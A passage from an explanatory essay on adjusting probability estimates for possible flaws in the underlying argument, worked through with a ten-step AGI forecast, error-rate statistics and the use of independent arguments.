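| 1% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 4.9% |
| 30% | 0.9% | 6.3% | 14% |

Ord and colleagues suggest estimating the chance of a flaw by looking separately at an argument's theory, its model and its calculations:

P(sound argument) = P(adequate theory) × P(adequate model given the theory) × P(correct calculations)

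They require an adequate theory or model instead of a true one, because a simplification does no harm if its predictions are accurate enough for the purpose. In the AGI forecast, the theory includes the comparison between computers and brains, and the model is the list of ten steps. Someone who gave the theory a 98% chance of being adequate, the model a 93% chance, and the calculations a 99% chance of being correct would get a 90% chance that the argument is sound. This estimate is itself a short chain of probabilities and can go wrong like any other.

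Records of past mistakes give some guidance. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat retraction rates as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on them. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. An elementary search program in a widely used software library had a bug that nobody found for nine years.

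But these records mainly concern calculations, and multiplying ten percentages is easy to check. The greater danger in a chain is that its steps overlap or leave out a route. There is no comparable record of such faults, so a forecaster has to rely on criticisms of the particular chain. Critics of the AGI forecast made a fairly good case that its first two steps overlap, so a 10% chance of some structural fault seems low.

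But the chance of a fault and the chance of the outcome given a fault must cover the same faults. If the only fault is that the second step repeats part of the first, the corrected product is at most 1.0%, well below 20%. Counting minor faults raises the chance of a fault but lowers the chance of the outcome given a fault. For example, someone might give a 40% chance to a minor fault that raises the answer to 1%, a 10% chance to a serious fault that raises it to 20%, and the remaining 50% to the original 0.4%. The total is then 2.6%, close to the result of the simpler calculation.

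To choose the 20%, the forecaster can ask what she would believe if she had never seen the chain. 20% is well within the range of the contest judges' estimates, and the table's 45% is at the top of it. She could also use a direct estimate of her own or the record of similar forecasts. These sources have biases too, and a faulty chain may still contain sound evidence. For instance, the cost of running an AGI could remain a serious obstacle even if the ten steps were badly arranged. In that case she should choose a figure below the judges' estimates. She should also leave out any missing route that she has already added to the total, or she will count it twice.

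Ord and colleagues argue that a hidden flaw in an extremely low estimate is more likely to mean that the estimate is too low than too high, because almost any alternative is higher. The same reasoning lowers estimates that are extremely high. For example, if an argument gives a 95% chance of ruin, but has a 10% chance of being flawed, in which case the chance of ruin would be 50%, the total is 90.5%. Soares allowed for this when he listed the possibility that his whole model was wrong among the reasons for hope. For estimates in the middle, the direction of the correction is unclear and the correction is usually small.

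Another objection is that any argument might be flawed, so none could justify a very low probability. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that both are flawed. If a different method also gave 0.4% for the AGI forecast, and each method had an independent 10% chance of being faulty, the chance that both were faulty would be 1%. If the probability is still taken to be 20% when both are faulty, the total would fall from 2.4% to 0.6%. If the methods shared assumptions, so that the chance of both being faulty was 5%, the total would fall only to 1.4%.
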